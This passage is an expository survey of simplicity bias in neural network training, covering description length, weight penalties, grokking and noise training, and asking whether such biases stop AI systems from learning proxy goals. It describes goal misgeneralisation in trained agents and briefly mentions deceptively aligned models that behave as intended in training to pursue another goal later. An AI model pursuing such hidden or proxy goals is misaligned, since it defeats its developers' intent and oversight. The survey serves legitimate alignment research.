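# Simplicity biases in neural network training and out-of-distribution generalisation

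## Simple solutions, learned goals and behaviour outside the training data

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training process to settle on a simple solution, by some stated measure of simplicity, when many solutions fit the data equally well. Neural networks show this tendency, and it is one of the standard explanations of why they work on examples outside their training data. In AI safety, there is also a hope that simplicity bias will reduce the chance that a system does the right thing in training for a reason that stops working when circumstances change. It should help if such reasons are usually more complicated than the right one.

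A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and runs the network on many examples. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and an algorithm, nearly always some form of gradient descent, changes the weights step by step to lower the loss. Very different weights can reach the same low loss, so the loss alone does not determine which network training produces.

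### Fitting a curve

The same thing happens on a much smaller scale when someone draws a curve through points on a graph. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three curves for one set of noisy points. A straight line misses the bend in the data. A polynomial of degree n−1 can pass through any n points exactly, but it swings wildly between them because it reproduces the random noise along with the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. If the same source then produces a second batch of points, the exact curve usually misses them by a wide margin, while a third-degree curve with small errors on the first batch does much better.

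The obvious remedy is to forbid high-degree curves. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a softer one: allow a polynomial of very high degree, but add a penalty to the loss that grows with the degree of each term. If w_j is the coefficient of the term x^j, the training process minimises

data misfit + Σ γ^j · w_j², with γ greater than 1.

When the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly. Among these, the penalty selects the line itself, with every coefficient from the squared term upwards at zero. If the data curve, the higher coefficients move away from zero, but only as far as the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty.

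An inductive bias is whatever leads a training process to one solution among the many that fit the data equally well. Wilson's penalty is an explicit bias, and adding such a penalty is a form of regularisation. A network's design and training algorithm can also create a bias without an explicit penalty.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

The degree of a polynomial is a fine measure of complexity for polynomials and no use for anything else. A more general measure is description length: the number of bits needed to write down a model, plus the bits needed to write down the data given that model. In Grünwald's notation the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

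L(H) + L(D|H).

The second term equals −log₂ P(D|H), where P(D|H) is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the data. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a correct yes-or-no label, the label takes one bit to record. At a probability of 0.99, it takes about 0.014 bits. For the ten points, the straight line has two coefficients but leaves large errors to record, while the exact curve has ten coefficients and leaves no errors. The third-degree curve needs four coefficients and a short list of small corrections, and its total is typically the lowest. Statisticians call this scheme the two-part code.

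Description length is an awkward measure of simplicity because it depends on the language used. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. A theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data. But the constant can be large compared with the difference between two particular hypotheses, and then the choice of language decides which of them counts as simpler. The choice is harder for neural networks because their weights are continuous numbers, which a code has to round to some precision. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the choice of precision also affects the trade-off between model and data.

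There is a mathematical reason to expect short descriptions to predict well. Wilson gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ:

true error ≤ training error + Δ · √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis, given the network's architecture, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the range that the error can span. With errors between 0 and 1, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis of 1,000 bits has a true error at most 0.06 above its training error. For a hypothesis of 100,000 bits the margin is 0.59, which is close to no guarantee. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can still have a good guarantee if what it has learned compresses well.

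### New samples and new circumstances

"True error" in this bound means the average error on fresh examples from the same distribution as the training data, and the proof relies on the two distributions being the same. The bound therefore doesn't apply to out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution.

In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about what they looked like. Position was a spurious feature,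 meaning a property of the input that predicts the right answer in training but not outside it.

At least three rules solve the training pictures: classify by shape, classify by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures of the same kind, so a high test score doesn't show which one the network learned. The experiment used a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have classified by position. The architecture affects which rules are easy to express, and position is easy for a fully connected network but hard for a convolutional one.

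### From wrong answers to wrong goals

Unlike a classifier, a system that acts over many steps can be said to have a goal, so asking which solution training has picked means asking which goal the system has learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where all the doors in training happen to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward in every training maze, but they would lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and some red objects.

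A learned goal is what a trained system's behaviour is competently directed at, which may differ from what it was rewarded for. A proxy goal, such as "reach something red", is a learned goal that coincides with the intended one in training but diverges from it elsewhere. Neither term implies that the system wants anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour in some setting amounts to performing a task well, without requiring an inner representation of the goal. Hubinger and colleagues also use a narrower concept, an objective that the network represents explicitly and uses to search among possible actions. Behaviour alone does not show whether a given network contains such an objective.

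Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal out of distribution. It is easy to confuse with incompetence. Suppose a new courier spends his first month delivering to a single office block, where every parcel goes to the reception desk, and is then moved to a street of apartment buildings. He might get lost and deliver nothing, which would be a failure of competence. Or he might find every building quickly but leave each parcel with the doorman, although the labels name flats on the fourth floor. In that case he still has his skills, but he is using them to take parcels to the desk, and during the first month nobody could have distinguished that goal from taking them to the person on the label.

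Shah and colleagues produced both failures in the same trained agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a companion bot visited them correctly, so following the bot worked. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the bot for one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and lost reward at one sphere after another. The second outcome was much worse, because an agent that stands still or acts at random usually ends with a reward near zero.

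Incompetence and wrong goals also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans using one learned model of how the world works and another of which outcomes are worth having. Improving its model of the world will probably cure some incompetence. But if its model of which outcomes are worth having is wrong, a better model of the world lets it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

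Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers intended. The companion bot case involved no such error, and neither did the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of a level instead of to the coin that was always there in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two preconditions: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. They consider both easy to meet in real tasks, so they think whether the problem occurs depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, which include any bias towards simplicity.

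### The hope as an argument

The hope that a simplicity bias will favour the intended goal over its proxies rests on four premises.

1. Among solutions that fit the training data equally well, training selects a simple one.
2. By the measure of simplicity that training uses, the intended solution is simpler than the solutions that fail out of distribution.
3. This selection also acts on goals, including goals that produce identical behaviour in training.
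4. What holds for small regularised networks holds for large models.

If all four are true, developers have a general tool against proxy goals and do not need to know in advance which proxies to look for. That would be valuable, since nobody can list every way the world might differ from the training data.

Premise 1 is only about the training process and does not specify the source of the simplicity bias. Hubinger and colleagues name two sources, an explicit penalty and an implicit preference due to the architecture, and these might favour different solutions.

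Premise 2 requires the intended solution to be simpler than each rival that would fail outside the training data, not merely simple. The relevant measure of simplicity is the one that operates in training, which may differ from the one a person would choose. For example, "reach a door" and "reach something red" are about equally long in English, but for a network that receives pixels, redness may be far easier to detect than a door.

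Premise 3 is needed because a penalty on weights applies to the whole network, whose weights together encode skills, knowledge and whatever serves as a goal. *Explaining inner alignment to myself*, a forum essay on learned objectives, presents this as the reason the usual ways of shaping a bias are hard to apply here, because any preference about the objective has to act on the entire learned algorithm. The hardest version of the premise concerns deceptively aligned models, hypothetical systems that behave as intended in training only because this serves a different goal later.

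Premise 4 extends the other three from networks small enough to train many times to systems with billions of weights, which developers train in several stages on very broad data. A penalty might select the intended rule in a small network but have no noticeable effect on the goals of a large one.

### Why a proxy goal may not resemble an overfitted curve

Curve fitting makes the argument look stronger than it is. The exact curve through ten noisy points has to store the noise, so by almost any reasonable measure it is more complicated than the pattern that produced the points, and a simplicity penalty pushes towards the truth. The proxy goal "reach something red" stores no noise and leaves out whatever makes a door a door. It can therefore easily be simpler than the goal of reaching a door, in which case the same penalty pushes towards the proxy.

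Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put this into the language of the two-part code. They treat the learner as an ideal compressor, which is an idealisation of real training. Apart from a constant, the expected cost of a model p after N training examples is

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the model and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a spurious model is short but predicts somewhat worse than the robust one. With few examples it wins on length. The robust model takes over once N exceeds

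(L_robust − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_robust).

If the robust model is 1,000 bits longer but saves a tenth of a bit per example, the switch to it comes at 10,000 examples. More data, or more varied data, can therefore overcome a simple shortcut.

More data can produce a switch from the spurious model to the intended one only if the spurious model makes mistakes in training. In the mazes with red doors, the proxy goal makes none. Both goals predict the rewards equally well, so the denominator is zero and length alone determines which is chosen, however many such mazes are added. A proxy goal that matches the intended one throughout training is therefore the purest test of premise 2, because the data don't favour either goal.

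Unreliable solutions can also be more complex than the robust one. Marty and colleagues describe a model that uses incidental marks in an image to infer which collection it came from, then adjusts its prediction to that collection. This model beats the robust one on the training data but may fail on a new collection. Because it has to encode all those marks, a preference for short descriptions works against it until there is enough data for its better fit to outweigh the extra length. Marty and colleagues call simplicity bias a "double-edged sword" because it favours the robust solution over more complex unreliable ones, but also favours simpler unreliable solutions over the robust one.

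Opinions differ on whether proxy goals are usually simpler than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn, partly because they may rely on simpler features and partly because they may bring reward more often. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, also tentatively suggests that agents tend to learn the simpler of several goals, though it relies on intuition. Ngo and colleagues give an example in which the simpler goal was the more useful one. "Follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", and the language model InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. By the same reasoning, training would remove the restrictions from a bad goal just as readily, and Ngo and colleagues conclude that it favours simple goals "but not necessarily desirable ones".

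## Penalties on weights: weight decay, weight elimination and sparsity

A designer can create a simplicity bias directly by adding a charge for the network's weights to the training loss. Training then minimises

training loss + λ · C(w),

where C(w) is the cost of the weights and λ sets how much that cost counts against the fit to the data. Such penalties are the easiest place to test premise 1, since the formula shows exactly what counts as simple.

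### Three ways to charge for a weight

The squared penalty, or L2 penalty, is C = Σ w². Its slope at each weight is proportional to that weight, so it shrinks every weight by the same percentage at each step of gradient descent, which is called weight decay. A weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing its magnitude. Hinton and Le Cun each proposed weight decay for neural networks in 1987, and statisticians know it as ridge regression.

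The absolute-value penalty, or L1 penalty, is C = Σ |w|. It pushes small weights toward zero as hard as large ones, so a weight that does little to improve the fit goes to zero and stays there.

Rumelhart proposed a third penalty in 1987, called weight elimination. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, later published the details. The formula is

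C = Σ (w²/w₀²) / (1 + w²/w₀²),

where w₀ is a scale that the experimenter chooses. A weight far below w₀ costs about (w/w₀)², as under weight decay. A weight far above w₀ costs almost exactly 1, whatever its size, so the sum is roughly a count of the weights larger than w₀. If w₀ is very large, every weight falls in the first group and the penalty turns back into weight decay.

The difference already shows with one weight. Suppose the data alone would set it to a, the misfit is ½(w − a)², and λ = 0.5 with w₀ = 1. The weight then settles at these values:

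| Best fit without a penalty | Squared | Absolute | Weight elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.91 |

The squared penalty halves both weights. The absolute penalty shrinks each by 0.5, stopping at zero. Weight elimination halves the small weight and barely changes the large one.

Each penalty also corresponds to a prior, an assumption about the weights made before seeing any data. The most probable network, given the data, is the one that maximises P(data | weights) · P(weights). The negative logarithm of this product is the training loss plus the penalty, so a penalty λC(w) corresponds to a prior proportional to e^(−λC(w)). The squared penalty gives a bell curve around zero with variance 1/(2λ). The absolute penalty gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and makes large weights more probable than the bell curve does. Weight elimination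 gives a bump around zero that levels off to a positive constant for large weights. Weigend and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of "noise" weights, which come from the bump, and relevant weights, which can have any size up to some maximum. Raising λ narrows the bump, so a weight has to be closer to zero to count as noise.

A prior can also serve as a code, because the negative logarithm of a probability is a length in bits. A weight penalty is therefore a description length for the weights under a rather crude code. Weigend and colleagues arrived at their penalty, weight elimination, in this way. They estimate a network's description length as roughly the number of weights times the number of bits per weight, and weight elimination is meant to reduce the number of weights.

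### Two weights for one signal

The three penalties differ most when different weights can produce the same output. Weigend and colleagues consider a unit that receives one signal through two connections, with weights w₁ and w₂. Only the sum S = w₁ + w₂ affects the output, so the penalty, not the data, determines how S is split between the two weights.

For two weights with a fixed sum S = w₁ + w₂, the squared penalty is w₁² + w₂² = S²/2 + (w₁ − w₂)²/2, which is lowest when the weights are equal. The absolute penalty is S however the sum is split, provided neither weight is negative.

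Under weight elimination, the best way to split S between the two weights depends on how large S is compared with w₀. An equal split, with both weights at S/2, has the lowest penalty as long as the penalty curve bends upwards there, because moving a little weight from one connection to the other then raises one penalty by more than it lowers the other. The curve x²/(1 + x²) stops bending upwards at x = 1/√3, so the equal split stops being the best when S/w₀ passes 2/√3, about 1.15 (Weigend and colleagues give about 1.1). Beyond that point, one weight grows and the other shrinks. The best split is 1.91 and 0.09 in units of w₀ when S is twice w₀, and 2.97 and 0.03 when S is three times w₀. The smaller weight never quite reaches zero, because the gradient of this penalty shrinks to zero as a weight approaches zero.

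This matters for proxy goals because two features that always occur together in training give the network the same signal twice. In the mazes where every door is red, suppose the network has one input for "door" and another for "red". A squared penalty makes it rely equally on both, so in a maze with blue doors it would still respond to a door, at half strength. Weight elimination with a small w₀ makes it rely on only one of them, and the penalty does not favour "door" over "red".

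The penalties do favour one feature if the two differ in scale. If "red" reaches the unit at three times the strength of "door", nine tenths of the unit's output comes from "red" in the solution with the smallest squared penalty, and all of it does in the solution with the smallest absolute penalty. A strong feature needs only a small weight, so it incurs a small penalty under all of these measures, whether or not it is the feature the designer intended.

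### Choosing λ, and the sunspot forecasts

If λ is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, it drives every weight to zero. The right value also differs between tasks and between stages of training, so Weigend and colleagues adjust it as the network trains. They start with λ = 0 so that the network can use all its weights. After each pass through the training data, they compare the training error with the error after the previous pass, a running average of past errors, and a preset target.

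- If the error is below the target or still falling, they raise λ by a tiny step, of the order of 10⁻⁶.
- If the error is above the target and has just risen, but is still below its running average, they lower λ by the same step.
- If it has risen and is above the running average as well, they cut λ by a tenth, to keep the penalty from "devouring the whole net".

A pure description-length theory would not need λ, since it measures both the model and the errors in bits. Weigend and colleagues explain that they include λ because their penalty captures only part of a network's complexity, and only approximately.

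They tested the method on yearly averages of sunspot numbers, a standard series for comparing forecasting methods. Weight elimination left three hidden units (the units between input and output), and the network's error on years outside the training set was half that of the benchmark, a statistical model by Tong. They then gave the network 48 past years as input instead of 12. Extra inputs usually make overfitting worse, but the forecasts did not deteriorate, because the network did not use the irrelevant ones. They also applied the method to currency exchange rates.

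The sunspot result supports the hope that a weight penalty improves curve fitting by removing stored noise. It provides no evidence about proxies, because the experiment was not designed to include a misleading feature that predicted sunspots in the training years and then stopped predicting them.

### Pruning and exact zeros

A network is sparse if it has few non-zero weights or few active units. An absolute-value penalty can produce sparsity during training. The usual alternative is pruning, in which engineers train a full network, delete the weights that seem to matter least (often the smallest), train the remaining ones a little more, and repeat. The deleted weights are exactly zero, and the network needs less memory and energy to run.

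*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that heavy pruning barely reduces an image classifier's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its first guess is right. The images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most were harder than average for both networks and people. The pruned weights had therefore mattered mostly for difficult images, which hardly affect average accuracy. The paper advises caution before deploying compressed networks in sensitive domains.

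This finding casts doubt on the assumption that a sparser network has kept the general rule and dropped unneeded detail. It may instead have kept whatever handles typical images. But difficult images differ from images from a new distribution, on which pruning could improve accuracy if the deleted weights had served a spurious feature. Average accuracy on familiar images isn't enough to tell which of these has happened.

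Sparsity may be more useful for finding out which rule a network has learned. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports experiments on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, trained with most of their weights at zero. For each of several simple tasks, the experimenters looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task, called a circuit. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with a comparable loss on the training text. When the experimenters disabled only the nodes in a circuit, a tiny fraction of the total, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the network depended on the circuit. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining non-zero weights each have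 a meaning that an observer can state and check, far more than in dense models.

Sparsity could make it easier to check which rule a network has learned, though none of this makes the network more likely to learn the intended one. In the stars and moons example, a high test score did not show whether the network had learned shape or position. If the circuit has only a few dozen connections, a person could inspect them to find out.

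### Grokking

The clearest demonstration that a weight penalty can change which solution a network learns comes from modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The experimenters train the network on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and test it on the rest.

A network trained to add numbers modulo 113 can memorise the training pairs or learn a rule that works for all pairs. The rule that researchers have found in trained networks is trigonometric. It treats numbers as positions around a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn, and adds them by rotation. Surprisingly, the network first reaches perfect accuracy on the training pairs while doing badly on the test pairs. Much later, with no new data, its accuracy on the test pairs climbs to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues discovered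 this effect and named it grokking.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by the cost of the two solutions under weight decay. The network gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the training loss falls as the logit of the right answer pulls further ahead. Once all the training answers are right, the easiest way to lower the loss further is to make the weights larger, which scales up all the logits. Weight decay pushes the other way. Between two mechanisms that both answer correctly, the one that produces larger logits from the same total size of weights gives more for its price, and Varma and colleagues call it more efficient. Grokking then needs three things:

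1. one mechanism that generalises and one that only memorises;
2. a general mechanism that is more efficient than the memorising one;
3. a general mechanism that takes longer to learn.

Memorisation comes first because it is quick. As the general mechanism slowly forms, training can lower the total loss by shifting weight to it, and test accuracy rises. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a small simulation with two ready-made mechanisms. The delay appeared when all three conditions held. When they made the general mechanism less efficient, it never grew. When both mechanisms learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, with no delay.

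A memorising mechanism needs larger weights with each additional pair, while the general rule needs weights of the same size for 1,000 pairs as for 10,000. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than the general rule below some critical dataset size. The two-part code has the same kind of crossover, measured in bits instead of the size of the weights.

Varma and colleagues tested the claim about weight size by isolating the two mechanisms. They trained some networks on random labels, so these could only memorise, and others on large datasets, so these relied almost entirely on the general rule. To reach the same logit, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the others did not. Results varied widely between runs, and a few memorising networks reached the same logit with smaller weights than the general ones.

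The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If a network has already learned the general rule and training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size, weight decay should make it return to memorising. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero when the subset was small enough. The transition was sharp, and the subset size at which it happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicted this too, since the strength affects both mechanisms alike. In 200 further runs on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size, at least six networks ended with a mixture of both mechanisms and intermediate accuracy, 83% in one example.

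Ungrokking is strong evidence for premise 1, because the network had already learned the right rule and lost it once memorising the reduced data incurred a smaller weight penalty. It is also a reason for caution about premise 2, because the same penalty that had led the network to the general rule later led it back to memorising.

The test pairs in these experiments come from the same table as the training pairs, so grokking is not strictly generalisation to a new distribution. The losing solution is overfitted and has to store every example, unlike a proxy such as "reach something red".

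### How much of grokking is due to weight decay

If weight decay selects the general rule, removing it should prevent grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that one-layer transformers did not grok without weight decay, and the general mechanism seemed not to form at all. But other experimenters had seen grokking happen without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect, which adds to the effect of the penalty.

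Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a reason why grokking so often fails without a penalty. Computers store numbers to limited precision. At the usual 32 bits, adding anything smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves it at 1. Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, adds up their exponentials, so when the right answer's logit is about 16 above another, the other's exponential is too small to change the sum. When this is true of all the other answers, the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer. Without a penalty, the logits keep growing until this happens, and learning stops before the general rule has formed.

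If that is right, fixing the arithmetic should be enough to produce grokking without a penalty. Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially for large logits. Trained on 40% of the pairs, a network with two hidden layers and ordinary softmax stayed at chance on the test pairs. With the new function and no penalty, the same network grokked, even as its weights grew substantially. In another experiment, they discarded the part of each update that only scales up the existing weights. That network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a memorising phase. On this account, weight decay helps mainly because it stops the runaway growth.

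Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also observed grokking with growing weights. They used distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate the output probabilities of an older one (the teacher). The teacher had already learned arithmetic modulo 113, and the student learned it modulo 107 from only 20% of the pairs. Networks without a teacher did not generalise from so few pairs, with or without weight decay. The student generalised quickly even without weight decay, although it did somewhat better with it. Singh and colleagues say that this refutes the link between grokking and weight decay. That seems too strong, because the teacher's outputs already carry information about the general solution, so the student does not have to find it from the data alone. In their own comparison without a teacher, on 30% of the pairs and with the repaired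 softmax, networks without weight decay had still not grokked after 15,000 steps, which is evidence for the link.

So small weights are not necessary for the general rule, and the claim that weight decay causes grokking was too simple. The claim that weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs has held up better. Rounding errors can explain why a network never leaves its memorised solution, but it is hard to see how they would make it abandon a general rule it has already learned, as happens in ungrokking. The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained found the general rule without a penalty, which suggests that something else led them to it.

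*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) explains how weight decay helps determine the timing of grokking. It analyses linear models, where some combinations of weights have no effect on any training prediction. Fitting the data doesn't change these combinations, so they keep their initial values and distort predictions on new inputs until weight decay shrinks them. When weight decay is weak, the delay before the model generalises is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay and β is the momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Kim found the same scaling in neural networks trained on modular addition.

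Weight decay can improve behaviour on new inputs by removing components of the weights that the training data leave completely unconstrained. A proxy goal is different because it produces the network's rewarded behaviour in training, so the training loss would rise if decay weakened the goal and nothing replaced it.

### When decay removes the right feature

Weight decay can also be too strong. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises experiments by Manir and Rupa in which networks with too little decay stayed at the memorising stage, while those with too much could not form the representation that the general rule needs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for the trigonometric structure to form in modular addition.

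Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a simple model whose behaviour can be calculated. Each input has one core feature, which always gives the right label but has a small amplitude ε, and many nuisance features that are pure noise. In any finite training set, the noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance, so the network can use it to fit many of those labels. The core feature reaches the output through two successive weights, u and v, so its influence is θ = εuv. The network relies fully on the core feature when θ = 1.

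The penalty is the ordinary squared one, but it acts differently on two weights in a row. Since u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|, the cheapest way to obtain a given θ costs (λ/ε)·|θ|, which is an absolute-value penalty on the core feature's influence. It can therefore push that influence to exactly zero. And the price has ε in the denominator, so a feature ten times fainter costs ten times as much to use. Training ends at

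θ = 1 − λ/(εq), or at zero if that is negative,

where q, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of the labels the noise features cannot fit.

One of their experiments had 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, so q was about 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, θ was 0.9 and the network grokked. With ε = 0.01 and the same λ, θ was zero, so the network relied entirely on noise and did no better than chance on new inputs, even though the core feature was present and accurate in every training example. With a weaker penalty, or none, it learned the core feature after a delay. Gning and Dohmatob conclude that weight decay is not necessary for grokking and that too much of it can prevent the network from reaching good test accuracy.

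Premise 2 fails in this model because weight decay penalises large weights, and the intended rule needs large weights to use a faint feature. The intended rule is still simpler to describe in words, since it uses one feature and the alternative uses 360.

### Small weights and short descriptions

Penalising a better measure of simplicity might therefore work better. Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives an extreme example of complexity that weight penalties don't measure. Someone could write *War and Peace* in binary and store the digits after the point in a single weight. The weight would lie between 0 and 1, so an absolute or squared penalty on it would be very small, and a network with one such weight would also count as very sparse. Real weights have limited precision, but a large network can spread the digits over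 many of them.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared the penalties on small artificial languages, such as strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, or strings of correctly matched brackets. A network reads a string symbol by symbol and gives the probability of each possible next symbol. For each language they had a "golden" network whose probabilities match the true ones exactly. They started training from this network to see whether it was kept under each penalty. Training with a good objective should keep a perfect solution or reach another that is just as good.

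Abudy and colleagues penalise description length, the number of bits needed to write down the network's units and connections, with each weight written as a fraction. The weight 0.1 has a short code because it is 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 takes many more bits because it is 1117/50,000. Gradient descent cannot minimise this penalty, because the code length jumps as a weight changes and so has no slope to follow. They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score best.

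In the first experiment the algorithm could change both the weights and the architecture. The table gives the excess of the final network's test loss over the theoretical optimum, in per cent:

| Language | Description length | Absolute | Squared | No penalty, size capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
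| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The search did not keep the perfect solution under the ordinary weight penalties. For the language with one kind of bracket, the golden network takes 113 bits to describe. The search ended with a 113-bit network when the penalty was description length, and with a 1,140-bit network when it was the squared penalty. The larger network fitted the training strings better than the true grammar does. Its many small weights added little to the penalty and stored accidents of the sample. On the two-bracket language, both weight penalties did worse than a cap on size with no penalty.

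The penalties did less damage when the algorithm could change only the weights. On the three counting tasks (the first three rows of the table), both penalties then stayed within about 1% of the optimum. On the other three tasks, the squared penalty still did badly, reaching 39% above the optimum on the fragment of English.

In a third experiment, Abudy and colleagues used gradient descent on the three counting tasks. Training again moved the weights away from the golden networks. The excess for brackets was 5.0% with the absolute penalty and 4.4% with the squared one, compared with 1.0% with no penalty and 0.8% before training. The loss on the training strings also rose under both penalties, so the penalties were pulling the weights away from the values that the rule needs, not causing overfitting. They tried only one strength, λ = 1, and one random seed, and a weaker penalty might well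 have done less harm.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of research, compares a perfect network for the language of equal a's and b's with the best network found by training. The two had almost the same loss on the training data, but their accuracy on the test strings was 100% and about 77%. With a squared penalty at λ = 0.1, the total was about 37,200 for the perfect network and 42 for the trained one. With an absolute penalty, the totals were 250 and 17. The perfect network's totals were higher because some of its weights are very large. Its description length, however, was shorter, at about 3,900 against 5,900. Another perfect network with smaller weights might exist, so these figures show only that training with a weight penalty of that strength would not reach this particular solution.

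Description length has an advantage in these experiments, but a narrower one than Abudy and colleagues suggest. They never ran it under gradient descent, though they describe its advantage as independent of the optimisation algorithm. At least one of the golden networks, the one for brackets of a single kind, came from an earlier search that had already minimised description length, which gave that penalty a favourable start. The penalty also did not keep every solution perfect. For the fragment of English, it led to a network that was less than half as long as the golden one but gave zero probability to a symbol that could occur.

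The test scores are also a weaker measure of performance on unfamiliar inputs than the test sets might suggest. For equal a's and b's, the test includes strings with up to 1,000 more a's than any training string, which is a real change of distribution. But the score weights each string by its true probability, and strings with more than 20 a's have a combined probability of less than 0.1%. A network could fail on all of them with little effect on its score, unless it gave some correct symbol a probability of almost zero.

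Together with grokking, these experiments suggest that the usefulness of weight decay depends on the task. In modular addition with enough data, the penalty favours the general rule because it needs less weight than memorising does. The penalty works against the known exact rule in the counting languages, because that rule needs a few large weights. Premise 1 holds in both cases, with simplicity measured by the size of the weights. Experimenters have had to find out task by task whether the intended solution is simple by that measure.

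Penalties measured in bits are still mostly theoretical for large models. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there are description-length objectives for transformers whose minimisers compress any dataset as well as possible, up to an additive constant, as computing resources grow. It also notes that such objectives may be difficult to optimise.

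## Penalties on sensitivity to the input

A weight penalty measures a network's simplicity by its parameters, although the network's behaviour on new inputs depends on the function those parameters produce. An input-robustness penalty measures the function directly, by how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. A constant function is the simplest by this measure, and training moves away from it only as far as the improvement in fit outweighs the increase in the penalty.

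### Adding noise to the inputs

Training on noisy inputs is one way to penalise sensitivity to the input without adding a term to the loss. Each time the network receives a training example, the experimenter adds fresh random noise to the input and leaves the target output unchanged. The network then has trouble fitting any single point exactly, because the point never appears in the same place twice. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derives the effect of small noise on the loss.

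Take a network with one input x and one output y(x), and let t be the desired output. The noise ξ has mean zero and variance η². For small noise,

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″.

Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ average to zero and ξ² averages to η², which leaves

(y − t)² + η²(y′)² + η²(y − t)y″.

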